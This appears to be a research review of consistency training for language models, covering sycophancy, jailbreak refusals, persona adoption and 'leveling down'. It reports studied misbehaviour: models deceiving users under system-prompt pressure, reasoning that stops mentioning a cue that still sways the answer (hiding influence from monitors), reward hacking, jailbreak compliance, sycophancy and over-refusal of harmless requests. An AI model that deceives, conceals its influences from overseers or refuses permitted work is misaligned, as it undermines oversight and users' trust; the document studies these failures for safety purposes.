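BCT did make some behavior worse. On questions accompanied by an argument for a wrong answer, BCT raised bias toward that answer by 14.4 points. Shah suggests that the model learned to engage with other views when it should have pushed back. The last row shows a larger drop. The researchers gave the model biographical facts about one of five notorious people, such as Hitler or Ted Bundy, and scored how well its answers matched human values. When the facts came after the question, BCT lowered the score by 30 points. The control lowered it by 10, so ordinary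 fine-tuning may account for about a third of the drop. Shah's earlier post found no significant change on this version of the test, so the result needs repeating.

### Is it a loss if the model won't become Marie Curie?

The main persona experiment, which trained the model on facts about Hitler, covered 24 harmful and 20 benign people and fictional characters. The model is Gemma-3-27B in the paper's main text but Gemma 2 27B in its appendix, including in the setup description and full results. The appendix is more likely to be right, since it also cites the Gemma 2 technical report.

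When the prompt contained 32 biographical facts about a person, the model without consistency training almost always took on that person's identity. Its answers averaged 11 out of 100 for alignment with human values when the persona was harmful and 90 when it was benign.

| Training | Identity adopted: harmful / benign (%) | Alignment score: harmful / benign |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93 / 97 | 11 / 90 |
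| BCT | 0 / 0 | 100 / 100 |
| MLPCT | 0 / 0 | 100 / 60 |
| AttCT | 49 / 52 | 49 / 98 |
| ACT | 39 / 49 | 69 / 96 |

MLPCT's lower score on benign personas may not reflect a real loss. It scored exactly 60 on each of the 20 benign personas, from Mozart to Rosa Parks, and exactly 100 on every harmful one. Twenty separate measurements would rarely agree so well, so the model may have been giving one stock answer, or something may have gone wrong in the scoring. Reading the answers would show which. The paper says that the model could no longer engage constructively with biographical context. If the loss is real, it is over-generalization, because benign personas were not in the training pairs.

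BCT scored 100 for everyone, but it also stopped the model from adopting any benign identity. Whether this is a loss depends on what the user wanted. If a prompt only contains facts about Marie Curie and the user asks "What is your name?", the model should probably give its own name. Its answer before training, "Marie Curie", was a harmless mistake. But if a teacher asks the model to play Curie for a history class, refusing would make it less useful.

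The experiment tested only the first kind of case, with biographical facts and no clear request for role-play. It therefore doesn't show that BCT removed any valuable behavior, but it gives some reason to worry that it did. Training on facts about Gandhi instead of Hitler had the same effect, so the model had apparently learned to reject any persona suggested by the context. The obvious test would be to check whether the model still follows explicit requests for harmless role-play.

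BCT's perfect scores are also weaker evidence of generalization than they seem. The researchers held out 43 of the 44 personas from training, but the four test questions were among the 19 training questions. The model could have learned how to answer those four questions regardless of what came before them.

### Repairing conditional misalignment

BCT's most convincing success involves a fault left by another safety method, inoculation prompting, which lets developers train a model on data that contains bad behavior without making the model bad in general. During training, the developer adds a system prompt that describes the bad behavior, such as giving reckless advice about extreme sports. The model learns to associate the behavior with that prompt and behaves well without it. But if someone later restores the prompt, the misbehavior returns, including on questions that aren't about sports.

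Gautam and Shah tested three open models that almost never gave misaligned answers without a system prompt, but did so 28.9% to 40.4% of the time when the training prompt was restored. They then trained each model on about 200 of its own answers from without the prompt, so that it would give the same answers with the prompt. The misalignment rate fell to near zero with the prompt and stayed near zero without it, so the training leveled the models' behavior up.

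In a control experiment, training on 200 ordinary instructions removed only part of the misbehavior, so further fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the repair. The repair also worked for reworded versions of the prompt. The main exception was an instruction to be "a malicious, evil assistant", under which the models still gave misaligned answers about 11% to 17% of the time. The original models, before any of this training, gave such answers 60% of the time under the same instruction.

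A reader commented on the post that the model might learn to ignore system prompts in general. This would matter a great deal, because companies use system prompts to tell a model what product it is part of and what rules to follow. A reply accepts that the model might ignore instructions to give harmful advice, which may not be a bad thing. The experiments don't include harmless system prompts, such as an instruction to answer in French, but Qwen3-4B's collapse on IFEval after jailbreak training is a reason to test them.

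### A possible case of leveling down

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* reports the result that most resembles leveling down, but gives it little attention. It trained five models in its main jailbreak experiment, using a filter like that of Irpan and colleagues, and measured their compliance with new harmful requests. One test set came from the "vanilla" part of WildJailbreak, which contains harmful requests made without a jailbreak. The table gives compliance rates in percent, with 100 requests per set.

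| Model | ClearHarm: untrained / BCT / AttCT | WildJailbreak: untrained / BCT / AttCT |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 51 / 61 / 23 | 32 / 38 / 21 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49 / 51 / 24 | 29 / 37 / 27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35 / 27 / 31 | 31 / 22 / 27 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 / 34 / 30 | 17 / 22 / 25 |
| Qwen3-4B | 6 / 8 / 27 | 5 / 6 / 25 |

Before training, Qwen3-4B refused nearly everything. After AttCT, it complied with about a quarter of the requests in both sets. If the researchers presented the WildJailbreak requests without wrappers, as the name suggests, then the model became much worse at refusing unwrapped requests, which it used to handle well. This happened even though AttCT takes its targets from a frozen copy of the original model.

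Ordinary fine-tuning damage is an unlikely explanation, because BCT and MLPCT used the same filtered data and the same number of training steps, and each left Qwen3-4B's compliance on WildJailbreak at 6%. Something about matching attention seems to be responsible. The paper also reports that no method reduced general ability, but a test of broad knowledge could miss a change in how a model handles harmful requests.

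One AttCT result fits leveling down less neatly. The five models started with rates from 6% to 51% on ClearHarm, but after AttCT all of them were between 23% and 31%. If each model had only learned to match its own original behavior on plain requests, their final rates should have differed as much as that behavior did. AttCT may push every model toward the same mixture of refusing and complying, or it may produce replies that are hard for the judge to classify.

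To establish leveling down, the researchers would need to test the same held-out requests both plain and wrapped, before and after training. Leveling down would raise compliance with the plain requests and shrink the gap in compliance between plain and wrapped ones. If compliance rose equally for both, AttCT would have weakened Qwen3-4B's refusals without making them more consistent.

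## Does the model learn which cues to ignore?

The model mostly doesn't learn which cues to ignore. Consistency training teaches it to give a cue less weight, whether the cue is right or wrong. The training may also stop the model from mentioning a cue that still affects its answer. In one experiment, the training made models worse at following ordinary instructions.

### When a hint is worth following

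Suppose a model working alone answers 70% of questions correctly, and a user's hints are right 90% of the time. A perfectly consistent model ignores the hints and stays at 70%, 20 percentage points below the 90% it would score by always repeating them.

A model whose confidence tracks its accuracy can do better still. Suppose it gets 95% of the easier half of the questions right and 45% of the harder half, and the hints are equally reliable on both. If it keeps its own answers on the easier half and uses the hints on the harder half, it scores 92.5%. But if the user picks the hint at random from four options, the hint contains no information and the model should ignore it.

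The right policy therefore depends on how reliable the source is, which a bare "I think it's B" doesn't reveal. A consistency loss doesn't account for reliability.

When a model answers incorrectly on its own but correctly with a hint, it behaves better on the prompt with the hint. Training it to repeat its unaided answer is then leveling down in the strict sense. Average accuracy could still rise if most of the hints it receives are wrong.

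### Testing right and wrong cues

Earlier evaluations of these methods used only cues that named a wrong answer, so they couldn't detect this loss. Gupta and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with BCT, ACT, AttCT and rate matching, using the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions for all four. The models answered with a single letter, without reasoning first. In training, the cue was always a suggested answer placed before the question, and it was right on 239 of the questions. The tests used new questions and six kinds of cue:

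- **Suggested answer:** the user favors one option.
- **Distractor fact:** the prompt includes a trivial fact about one option.
- **Distractor argument:** the prompt includes somebody's argument for one option.
- **Post hoc:** the model appears to have already given an answer earlier in the conversation.
- **Wrong few-shot:** the prompt includes example questions with wrong answers.
- **Spurious squares:** a black square marks the answer to each example question, and also marks one option in the test question.

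Harmful-cue following is how often a wrong cue makes the model choose the cued option on questions it otherwise gets right. Helpful-cue following is how often a correct cue makes the model answer correctly on questions it otherwise gets wrong. A method counted as selective if it lowered harmful-cue following by at least 5 points and lowered helpful-cue following by no more than half as much. A model could meet this standard just by keeping its own answer when confident and following the cue when unsure.

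The table's first two columns of figures show how often the models followed wrong cues. The last three columns come from a separate test with 400 questions, six wordings of the suggestion and four positions for it in the prompt.

| Model and training | Wrong cues followed: trained kind (%) | Wrong cues followed: five new kinds (%) | Fall in harmful-cue following (points) | Fall in helpful-cue following (points) | Helpful fall ÷ harmful fall |
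|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, untrained | 49.0 | 54.6 | – | – | – |
| Gemma, BCT | 11.6 | 42.1 | 30.4 | 38.4 | 1.26 |
| Gemma, ACT | 24.1 | 47.9 | 25.2 | 30.9 | 1.23 |
| Gemma, AttCT | 25.7 | 48.6 | 21.2 | 28.0 | 1.32 |
| Gemma, rate matching | 9.1 | 28.2 | 37.7 | 41.6 | 1.10 |
| Llama, untrained | 55.5 | 42.1 | – | – | – |
| Llama, BCT | 35.0 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 14.6 | 3.55 |
| Llama, ACT | 23.6 | 32.6 | 18.6 | 24.7 | 1.33 |
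| Llama, AttCT | 27.4 | 34.8 | 17.1 | 23.2 | 1.36 |
| Llama, rate matching | 4.2 | 18.8 | 38.0 | 47.3 | 1.24 |

Every method made the models resist the trained cue, but none came close to the ratio of 0.5 that would count as selective. The ratio of 3.55 for BCT on Llama is not very informative, because harmful-cue following hardly fell. The untrained models followed correct cues more often than wrong ones, so helpful-cue following had further to fall, which could have raised the ratios. Gupta and colleagues therefore recalculated them using proportional falls and log-odds, and the lowest ratio for any of the four methods was 0.84.

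Another test compared correct and wrong cues on the same questions, using only those the model got wrong without a cue. This test is harder because the model has to recognize a correct answer it didn't choose on its own. Before training with ACT, Llama followed 66% of the correct cues and 57% of the wrong ones. Afterward it followed 18% and 15%. The other methods gave similar results, except in part for Gemma after rate matching. It followed few cues, but on the log-odds scale it favored correct ones more than before.

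Gupta and colleagues wrote down their predictions before running each experiment, and 14 of the 27 scored outcomes matched them. They correctly predicted for both models that every method would reduce helpful-cue following in every training run. They worked out the ratios and the same-question comparison afterward, so those results are exploratory.

The training data help explain the result. On 144 of the 239 questions where the cue was right, Gemma's own answer disagreed with it, so BCT trained the model to give a wrong answer. The same happened on 114 questions for Llama. The cues were also right only about 20% of the time, no better than guessing among four options, so it was reasonable to learn to ignore them. The experiment shows the effect of ordinary consistency training, but leaves open whether models can learn to tell right cues from wrong ones.

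### A fix that depends on where the cue appears

The models did not learn a general rule about suggestions either. ACT reduced harmful-cue following by about 92% when the cue came before the question, as in training, but by less than 10% when it came at the end of the prompt. AttCT showed the same pattern. With BCT, Llama followed wrong cues at the end of the prompt about a fifth more often than the untrained model did. Rate matching on Llama carried over best to the new position, reducing harmful-cue following by 97% when the cue came before the question and 62% when it came at the end.

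Rate matching also looked fairly robust on Gemma, but this was misleading because the trained model answered D on 54% of questions without a cue. A model that keeps answering D seems to resist every cue that names another letter. Gupta and colleagues applied a stricter count, which left out questions whose correct answer was the letter the model chose most often and treated every wrong answer as following the cue. By this count, rate matching removed only 10% of the following of harmful cues placed at the end of the prompt, compared with 14% for BCT.

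Another control trained the models on the same answers as BCT but without any cues. On Gemma, this achieved two thirds of BCT's reduction in following the trained cue, so much of that reduction came from training on the model's own answers. Llama followed cues more often after this training, and its rate for the five new kinds of wrong cue rose from 42.1% to 54.5%.

To see how cues still caused errors, the researchers looked at a few attention heads, the parts of a Transformer that move information between tokens. They already knew these heads carried cues to the answer. Replacing the heads' activations with those from the prompt without a cue corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining cue-induced errors. Doing the same to random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%.

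With ACT and AttCT, most of the change was in earlier layers. This suggests training weakens the signal before it reaches these heads. A weaker signal would reduce the influence of right and wrong cues alike, which fits the lack of selectivity.

### Can better targets teach selectivity?

Gupta and colleagues tried to make BCT selective by using the answer key. They kept the model's own answer as the target when it was correct, switched the target to the cued answer when only the cue was correct, and dropped all other questions. On Gemma, the ratio fell only from 1.26 to 1.06, and the model also resisted wrong cues less. This may be partly because, by their figures, only about a fifth of the Gemma examples they kept rewarded the model for changing its answer to match the cue.

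They also tried targets that treated the cue as 80% reliable. The ratio on Gemma was 1.45, slightly worse than for ordinary BCT. Placing the cues at different positions in training made the fix also work for cues at the end of the prompt, but the model then ignored correct cues there as well.

Other ways of reducing sycophancy have a similar drawback. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained four open models to keep a correct answer when a user objects without giving a reason, then tested whether the models still corrected wrong answers after seeing a reference note with real evidence. On a fact-checking dataset, Llama-3.1-8B gave in to unsupported objections 32.9 points less often, but it also corrected its mistakes 53.7 points less often. This is a clearer loss than ignoring a lucky guess, because the note gave the model a good reason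 to change its answer.

The trade-off doesn't always occur. On PopQA, a set of questions about less well-known people and things, the same training made Llama-3.1-8B better at both resisting pressure and using evidence. Ma and colleagues also trained models on both skills together, which helped, but there was still at least one dataset for each of the four models where it didn't improve at both skills.

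*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models that adopted more of a user's wrong answers also adopted more correct ones, with a correlation of 0.90 among open-weight models. The same link appeared across simple remedies, such as prompts that warn against sycophancy. A low sycophancy score can therefore simply mean that a model rarely changes its answer, even when the user is right.

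### Influence that the model no longer mentions

A developer can sometimes detect a cue's influence because the model mentions the cue while reasoning. BCT discourages such mentions. Its targets come from a prompt without the cue, so they never contain a sentence such as "You suggested B, but the calculation gives C." Training makes that sentence less likely, even though it shows the model openly resisting the cue.

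Imran and colleagues measured this effect in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B, both of which reasoned before answering. They trained the models on distractor arguments and tested them on all six kinds of cue, using difficult questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The switch rate is the share of questions on which adding the cue changed the model's answer to the cued option. The verbalization rate is the share of those switched responses that mentioned the cue.

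Both BCT and rate matching reduced switching on distractor arguments, and BCT reduced it more. On the five other cues, the two methods did equally well on Llama. On GPT-OSS-20B, rate matching reduced the average switch rate but BCT did not, mainly because BCT made the model much more likely to stick to a wrong answer planted earlier in the conversation.

The methods differed more in what the models mentioned. BCT substantially lowered the verbalization rate on distractor arguments and on the average of the other cues, in both models. A control that trained on uncued prompts kept the rate close to its original level, so further fine-tuning doesn't explain the fall. Rate matching caused no significant decline on any of the five other cues and raised their average on GPT-OSS-20B. It did lower the rate for distractor arguments on that model, so it does not fully protect against hidden influence.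 (Imran and colleagues give the verbalization rates only in charts.)

The way the measure works could explain part of BCT's decline. The models answered each question once with the cue and once without, and they got most of these questions wrong, so some switches would have happened by chance. A model has no reason to mention a cue that didn't affect it. In an invented example, 50 switches come from the cue and 5 from chance, and the model mentions the cue in 90% of the first group and 20% of the second, so the verbalization rate is 84%. If training cuts the switches caused by the cue to 10 and changes nothing else, the rate drops to 67%, even though the model is just as likely as before to mention a cue that changed its answer.

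But chance switches can't easily explain the difference between the methods. On Llama, BCT and rate matching reduced switching on the other cues by the same amount, but only BCT made the model mention those cues less. This is good evidence that BCT can hide an influence without removing it.

The test for whether a response mentioned the cue was also lenient. It counted any text that would make no sense without the cue, including indirect references. A monitor that wasn't told what to look for would miss some of these, so the drop in verbalization rates may overstate how much BCT reduces what such a monitor can detect.

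Rate matching needed less data than BCT but about four times as much computing. Imran and colleagues used 64 questions, each with two prompts, and sampled 128 answers to each prompt, or 16,384 answers in total. BCT used 4,096 training examples, half of them ordinary instructions.

### Attempts to reproduce earlier results

Gupta and colleagues also repeated the rate-matching experiment with the original training code and settings, and got a weaker effect. Before training, distractor arguments switched the model's answer 65% of the time. Training reduced this to 14.1% and 13.2% in the original evaluations at the middle of the three learning rates, but only to 36.2% and 35.0% in the two new runs. Results on the other five cues were closer, at 37.5% and 30.9% in the new runs compared with about 32% originally.

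The difference might come from random variation, since training lasted only 16 steps. The researchers also merged the trained adapter into the model's lower-precision weights before testing, which weakened rate matching in their other experiments. Their local software may also have used a different step size from the original training service. Prakhar Gupta is an author of both papers, so the check was not fully independent. It also covered only switching and did not retest the finding about hidden influence.

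The ACT and AttCT results replicated better. When Gupta and colleagues used the data and settings from *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Llama's results matched the published ones within sampling error. That paper reports almost no remaining bias on "held-out" tests, but those tests used new questions with familiar cue wordings. The selectivity experiments used five new kinds of cue, which is a harder test, and the same methods helped much less.

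Gupta and colleagues found that BCT lowered Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on MMLU from 59.6% to 51.2%, whereas Irpan and colleagues had earlier found no loss on the same model. The two versions of BCT differed in several ways. For example, Irpan and colleagues fine-tuned the attention weights themselves, while Gupta and colleagues trained a small adapter on top of them.

### Could models learn to ignore instructions?

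A model that learns to ignore part of a prompt may ignore too much. Irpan and colleagues raised this concern but found only a small effect on instruction-following, and they noted that their tests were not exhaustive. This evidence is weak because the tests measured whether the model refused harmless requests, not whether it followed instructions correctly.

Commenters on research forums have made a similar argument about system prompts. Suppose the system prompt contains an instruction to behave badly and the training target is a good answer. The model can reduce its loss by ignoring that one instruction, harmful instructions in general, or system prompts altogether, and the data may not favor the narrowest of these.

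The most direct evidence that this happens comes from *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (Tang and Khanna, 2026). Tang and Khanna studied two reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, QwQ-32B and a version of DeepSeek-R1. They used system prompts to pressure each model to deceive. Some prompts told the model to please the user, who then stated a false belief, and others gave it a persona with a reason to misstate a fact. They collected cases where the model answered truthfully in a neutral context but deceived the user under pressure. They then trained it to give the answer and reasoning from the neutral context under pressure too, which is essentially BCT.

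The training removed almost all of the deception, but the models also became worse at following harmless system-prompt instructions and at keeping secrets when the prompt asked them to. They also mentioned the pressure less in their reasoning. Tang and Khanna call this "context blindness". By their scoring, the models kept only about a third of the abilities the training was supposed to preserve. Ordinary capability tests did not reveal the problem.

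The choice of targets caused the damage, rather than the removal of deception. In an alternative version, the target reasoning showed the model first acknowledging the pressure and deciding not to let it change the answer. The training data also included harmless system-prompt tasks. Deception fell from 50–67% to 1.0–2.5%, while the models followed instructions and kept secrets about as well as before. Neither change was enough alone, so adding some ordinary instructions to standard BCT may not solve the problem.

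These results justify the worry about system prompts, and Qwen3-4B's 39-point fall in instruction-following after jailbreak training is further evidence for it. Tang and Khanna put all the pressure in system prompts, so their models learned to discount the part of the prompt that normally contains legitimate instructions. The risk may be smaller when the cue is a hint in the user's message, but neither Gupta and colleagues nor Imran and colleagues tested whether models trained to resist hints still followed their system prompts.

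## How can leveling down be detected and limited?

A developer can detect leveling down by measuring both sides of each pair before and after training. Measuring only the gap between them isn't enough, because it shrinks whether the worse side improves or the better side gets worse. Limiting leveling down takes several safeguards together, because each prevents only some failures.

### What to report before and after training

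The table compares three trained models with the model they came from. All the numbers are invented. The last column covers questions that the model gets wrong by itself and gives the share it answers correctly after a user suggests the right answer.

| Model | Refuses plain harmful requests | Refuses wrapped harmful requests | Gap | Answers harmless requests | Uses correct hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
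| Before training | 95% | 40% | 55 points | 94% | 70% |
| Leveled up | 95% | 95% | 0 | 93% | 68% |
| Leveled down | 40% | 40% | 0 | 95% | 70% |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The three trained models look equally good if we measure only the gap. The refusal rate on wrapped requests is enough to identify this leveled-down model, because it resists jailbreaks no better than it did before training. But if the model had ended up refusing 70% of both plain and wrapped requests, its refusal rate would have risen 30 points on wrapped requests and fallen 25 points on plain ones, and measuring only the wrapped rate would have missed the loss.

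The model that refuses everything looks safest on harmful requests, so the developer also has to test harmless ones. The last column is necessary because a model could ignore all hints, right or wrong, and still match the leveled-up model in every other column. The models that Gupta and colleagues trained nearly did this.

Developers should therefore report at least these four rates, each measured before and after training on the same prompts. For sycophancy training, accuracy without a cue replaces the refusal rate on plain prompts, and resistance to wrong cues replaces the refusal rate on wrapped prompts. Reporting the same figures for a control model would help distinguish leveling down from ordinary fine-tuning damage. Imran and colleagues built such a control by running their training on two copies of the same uncued question, so the model had no cue to learn to ignore.

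The harmless requests in the test set have to include some that look harmful. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested two existing jailbreak defenses on diffusion language models, which don't write strictly from left to right as most chat models do. With the defenses, the models refused fewer than 1% of ordinary science, mathematics and coding questions. But on XSTest, which includes harmless requests that look harmful, the defenses raised the refusal rate from 12% by 8 and 16 percentage points. The test set also needs harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, because Gemini's losses after BCT were largest on those.

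An overall rate can stay the same while individual answers change. Imran and colleagues point out that a cue could move a model toward the suggested option on half of the questions and away from it on the other half. Every answer would change but the overall rate would not, so they count switches question by question. For refusals, the equivalent is to count the plain harmful requests that the model refused before training but answers afterward, and to count separately those it answered before but refuses afterward.

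Gupta and colleagues recommend testing correct cues and new cue positions on the same questions used to test wrong cues. They also want researchers to state whether "held-out" means new questions or new kinds of cue. In their tests, the answer implied by the model's first output token differed from its written answer on up to a fifth of prompts. Merging the trained adapter into the model's lower-precision weights also changed the results of 48 of 51 trained models by more than the tolerance they had set in advance. A developer should therefore test the exact model that users will get, using its full written answers.

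### How many prompts are enough?

Irpan and colleagues measured over-refusal on 86 XSTest prompts and 105 WildJailbreak prompts. The table shows the share of these prompts that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered after training, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Test | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 77.9% (68.6–86.0) | 81.4% (73.3–89.5) |
| WildJailbreak | 73.1% (64.4–81.7) | 95.2% (90.4–99.0) |
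| Average | 75.5% (66.5–83.8) | 88.3% (81.8–94.2) |

The XSTest intervals for BCT and ACT overlap almost entirely, and the results differ by three prompts. The WildJailbreak intervals don't overlap. The intervals for the average overlap slightly, but they seem to have been calculated by averaging the endpoints of the XSTest and WildJailbreak intervals. That makes them too wide, because chance errors in two separate sets of prompts partly cancel out. Combining the standard errors instead gives about 69–82% for BCT and 84–93% for ACT. The evidence that BCT caused more over-refusal than ACT is therefore stronger than it appears from the published averages, although most of it comes from WildJailbreak.

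The small losses on the Gemma models are harder to judge. BCT reduced the share of harmless requests they answered by less than five percentage points, and a test of this size would usually miss a real loss of five points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends calculating in advance how many questions a test needs, and comparing two models question by question rather than by their averages.

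Let b be the share of prompts that the model answered before training and refuses afterward, and c the share that changed the other way. The loss is d = b − c. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the number of prompts needed is approximately

$$n \approx 7.85\,\frac{b + c - d^2}{d^2}$$

| How the answers change | Prompts needed to detect a 5-point loss |
|---|---|
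| 5% lost, none gained | about 150 |
| 8% lost, 3% gained | about 340 |
| 10% lost, 5% gained | about 460 |
| Different prompts before and after; rate falls from 95% to 90% | about 430 in each test |

A reasonable target is 300 to 500 prompts of each kind. If 8% of answers are lost and 3% gained, a test with 86 prompts has only about a 30% chance of detecting the loss, and a test with all 191 prompts has a 56% chance.

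Detecting a large loss takes far fewer prompts. Qwen3-4B's compliance rate on a set of 100 harmful requests rose from 5% to 25% after attention matching, which may be a case of leveling down. The 95% interval for that increase is about 10 to 30 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

Failing to find a significant loss doesn't show that there was none. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses equivalence tests, in which the researcher decides beforehand how large a change would matter and then checks whether the data rule it out. The method begins by comparing two samples from one unchanged model to measure how many answers flip by chance. If 5% flip each way by chance and the true loss is zero, ruling out a five-point loss takes about 310 prompts.

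Several other things can make a test less precise than it looks:

- **Related prompts.** Ten jailbreaks around one request provide less information than ten unrelated requests. On one reading test, Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error. Irpan and colleagues' 1,068 ClearHarm test prompts appear to combine a much smaller set of requests with several jailbreaks each, so their intervals may be too narrow if they treated the prompts as independent.
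- **Many comparisons.** A developer who checks four rates on several models will see some of them fall by chance. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, reanalyzed a public ranking. A third of the gaps between neighboring models were not significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.
- **Judge errors.** Irpan and colleagues labeled 104 responses to harmless requests themselves, choosing cases likely to be hard, and their AI judge agreed with them on 79%. If a judge is wrong 10% of the time in both directions, a true five-point loss looks like four points, and detecting it takes at least half again as many prompts.

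Sampling several answers to each prompt also reduces noise. In Miller's example, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers could cut it by more than two thirds. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to make results steadier. In a safety test, a model that complies with a request 40% of the time might appear to refuse it every time at a temperature of zero.

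### What each safeguard leaves unsolved

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Failure it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the reference behavior | Copying bad answers from the reference side | Over-refusal, and decline on the reference side |
| Anchoring the reference behavior | Decline on the reference side | Faults that were there from the start, and changes on other prompts |
| Mixing in harmless requests | Over-refusal | Ignoring correct hints, and some loss of resistance to attacks |
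| Fixing stable faults first | Entrenchment | Faults that nobody has found |
| Testing again after training | Releasing a damaged model without knowing it | Damage that the tests don't cover |

Filtering the training data, as Irpan and colleagues did, is the most direct protection against teaching bad behavior, but it probably protects BCT better than ACT. Suppose a model refuses a plain request half the time and happens to refuse it during filtering. BCT then trains on the saved refusal, while ACT trains on the activations from a prompt the model complies with half the time. Sampling several answers to each request and keeping only the requests the model always refuses would help, but it would shrink the dataset.

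Anchoring penalizes the reference side for moving away from its original behavior, which a filter can't do. Imran and colleagues left their anchor switched off, so it is unclear how much anchoring would help preserve refusals.

Irpan and colleagues expect that mixing in harmless requests would solve over-refusal. Experiments on other kinds of safety fine-tuning suggest that this helps but may not be enough. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) added one harmless request in the style of a jailbreak for every harmful one. Refusals of such harmless requests fell from 74–84% to 30–51% on a model with 8 billion parameters, and from 90–94% to 52–72% on one with 3 billion. The attack success rate on WildJailbreak rose by two to six percentage points but stayed below 8%.

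The type of harmless data matters more than the amount. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) compared about 22,000 general instructions with 248 harmless examples built around wording that also appears in harmful requests. The 248 matched examples gave a better balance between safety and helpfulness, while the general instructions left strong over-refusal. The ordinary instructions in the standard BCT recipe may therefore do little to prevent over-refusal. For consistency training, the closest match would be harmless requests in the same jailbreak wrappers as the harmful ones, with the model's answers to the unwrapped requests as targets.

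The first of Africa and Mani's three recommendations is to reduce stable faults such as sycophancy before consistency training, for example through supervised training or RLHF. This fits their finding that sycophancy rose in base Llama 3.1 8B but not in the instruction-tuned version. However, developers can only fix faults that earlier tests have found. The order of training matters in practice because, they note, developers who customize a base model may apply consistency training before RLHF.

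Their second recommendation is to avoid assuming that choosing from more candidate answers makes training safer. The scores these methods use often have little to do with whether an answer is misaligned.

Finally, they recommend searching for harmful behavior both before and after consistency training, even if the model has been through RLHF, and especially when moving to a different model size. Tests on their small models would have missed the rise in reward hacking at 70 billion parameters.

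One round of tests may not be enough either, since developers often fine-tune a model again later. Gupta and colleagues trained their consistency-trained models for 125 further steps on harmless instructions, and every model then followed wrong cues more often. The Gemma models lost between 19% and 45% of their improvement on average, depending on the method. The original model also followed cues more after the same fine-tuning, and the Gemma models showed no clear relapse once its increase was subtracted. Users still get a more sycophantic model, whatever the cause.

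Tests limit leveling down only if their results affect which model the developer releases. A developer could set a minimum for each of the four rates before training, then choose the model with the smallest gap among those that meet every minimum. This method applies what Mittelstadt and colleagues proposed for fair machine learning. In the table of invented numbers, it would rule out both the leveled-down model and the model that refuses everything.

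### The case for optimizing consistency

Researchers disagree about whether developers should use consistency training on models they release. Pres and colleagues argue for making self-consistency a general training goal. They define it with two relations, R between the prompts and S between the outputs. For sycophancy, R holds when two prompts ask the same thing but suggest different user preferences, and S holds when the answers mean the same. The score is

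$$\phi = \mathbb{1}[R \rightarrow S] - 1$$

This is −1 if the prompts are related but the answers aren't, and 0 otherwise. The framework also covers a model's descriptions of itself. For example, a model that says it would refuse a request should refuse when it gets that request. Pres and colleagues think this approach is practical because it is usually easier to judge whether two answers agree than to write the right answer.

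A small calculation shows why agreement alone is a risky goal. Suppose a model refuses a plain harmful request with probability p and the wrapped version with probability q. The chance that two sampled answers agree is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), so the average score is

$$\mathbb{E}[\phi] = 2pq - p - q$$

If a model refuses plain requests at rate p and wrapped requests at rate q, the slope of its consistency score with respect to p is 2q − 1, which is negative whenever q is below 50%. A model that refuses only 40% of wrapped requests can therefore raise its score by refusing fewer plain ones.

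Pres and colleagues' remedies include adding an ordinary objective and limiting how far the model may drift. Their framework also allows a third remedy, which is to add to S a requirement that each answer must meet on its own. In their example about users with different values, S requires the two answers to agree and each answer to follow the principles of the user's group.

For safety, S could require both answers to follow the developer's policy. A pair of answers to a harmful request would then score 0 if both were refusals and −1 otherwise, for an average of pq − 1. This average rises when either refusal rate rises, so leveling down would never improve the score. Refusing everything would still get a perfect score on harmful requests, so the training data would also need harmless ones. The developer would also need a judge that can recognize policy violations, which would require much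 of the human judgment that consistency training saves.

Pres and colleagues discuss harmful agreement only briefly. They cite Africa and Mani's finding that consistency training can amplify sycophancy, and warn that a model could consistently follow an unsafe policy. Strong pressure to be consistent might also encourage a model to form a picture of itself and its situation, which could help it anticipate oversight. They don't consider these objections decisive, because they expect consistent models that can describe their own behavior to be easier to oversee. They still consider tests for deception essential and don't argue for perfectly consistent models.

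Pres and colleagues' case depends largely on the ordinary objective rewarding good behavior where the consistency objective does not. This is doubtful for sycophancy, since they say that training on human preferences can encourage models to agree with users. A reward that favors flattery would not prevent a model from becoming consistently flattering. Their case is stronger for jailbreaks, where a developer can list the requests the model should refuse and check its answers against that list.

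Other supporters make narrower claims that depend on the model already behaving well on one side of each pair. Irpan and colleagues think BCT could replace fixed datasets, and Han and colleagues argue that on-policy training should be the default form of consistency training.

### The case for keeping it as a diagnostic tool

Imran and colleagues developed a consistency method but advise against adding consistency training to the standard alignment process for now. They reason that a fault such as sycophancy exists because some part of training rewards it, and that consistency training pushes against it without removing that reward. If both pressures are strong, the model may learn to behave consistently only in situations that resemble the consistency training and its tests. They also cite Africa and Mani's results as a reason for caution, but this support isn't fully independent because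 David Africa is an author of both papers.

This argument holds only if the model can tell when it is in such a situation and the original reward is strong enough for it to learn the distinction. Neither has been shown for consistency training. The worry is most serious for evaluation gaming, where the fault is recognizing a test. It is less serious when a user guesses the answer to a multiple-choice question, since the model has less reason to treat guesses in training differently from those in ordinary use.

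Developers may find it difficult to avoid consistency training altogether, because they already use related methods. Africa and Mani point out that developers trained Llama, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 partly by sampling several answers and keeping the best. They count this as consistency training when the model's own confidence or judgment determines which answer is best. Their advice to audit the results would apply to those models too.

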